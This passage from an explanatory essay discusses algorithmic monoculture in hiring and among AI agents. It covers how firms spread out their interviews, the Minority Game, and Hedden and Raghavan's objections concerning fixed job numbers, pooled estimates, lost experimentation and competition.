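At equilibrium, firms spread out. For example, one might interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth, but skip the second to avoid competition. When firms can interview very few people, N firms that spread out hire close to N times as many people as they would if they all interviewed the highest-scoring applicants. This is almost as good as having a central planner assign the interviews.

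To do this, each firm has to know which applicants its competitors are likely to interview. Baek and colleagues show that a firm can't easily learn this from its own hiring record. It might need hundreds of observations just to find out which of two groups of applicants offers better prospects. They recommend that hiring platforms show firms how much competition there is for each applicant.

The same advice applies to AI agents, but the timing matters. The firms in Baek and colleagues' paper reach equilibrium by adjusting one after another. If copies of a model all see the same report and respond at once, they may all switch to the same alternative and crowd that instead. The freight agents avoided this because they could see a carrier filling up before they chose.

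Sharing such information may also raise legal concerns. Ballestero and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who said that companies should ask whether their AI tools help them coordinate with competitors.

### Objections to the case against monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. A common worry is that a person whom one algorithm ranks low will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one however many algorithms firms use. Once a firm has hired its first choice, its second choice may be the next firm's first choice. On this view, Kim and colleagues' finding that shared models leave more applicants without an interview matters only if those models also change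 who gets a job.

This reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. In the Minority Game, the number of winners varies, from 50 when agents split 51–50 to none when they split 101–0. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their reply doesn't hold everywhere. Film festivals, for example, could all give their awards to the same actor.

They also consider the worry that using one algorithm wastes information, because many independent judgments are usually better than one. They propose combining the judgments in a single algorithm. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates hired better people than firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worst. The combined algorithm would be costly to build because it would still need all the separate estimates.

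Giving every agent a better forecast of the winning side doesn't help in the Minority Game, because the forecast fails if everyone acts on it, as in Arthur's bar problem. A central system could still help by telling different agents to choose different sides, but it would then be coordinating them instead of giving them all better advice.

Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of experimentation the strongest objection to monoculture. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record. If everyone shares the same record, a few early failures can lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. If separate groups keep separate records, it is more likely that at least one group will keep trying it. They prove that, over a long enough period, people who share a single record fail more often than separate groups to identify the better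 option. Any number of people can choose the same option in this model without reducing its value, so the objection concerns lost information rather than crowding.

Finally, they expect competition to limit monoculture. Drug companies that use the same AI wouldn't all develop the same compound, for example, because only one can patent it. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, found some support for this in a model and in experiments with AI-generated content. More competitors led to more varied output, but generally less varied than would be best for everyone. This result also assumes producers respond to competition, and at least one model in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment ignored the reward for differing.
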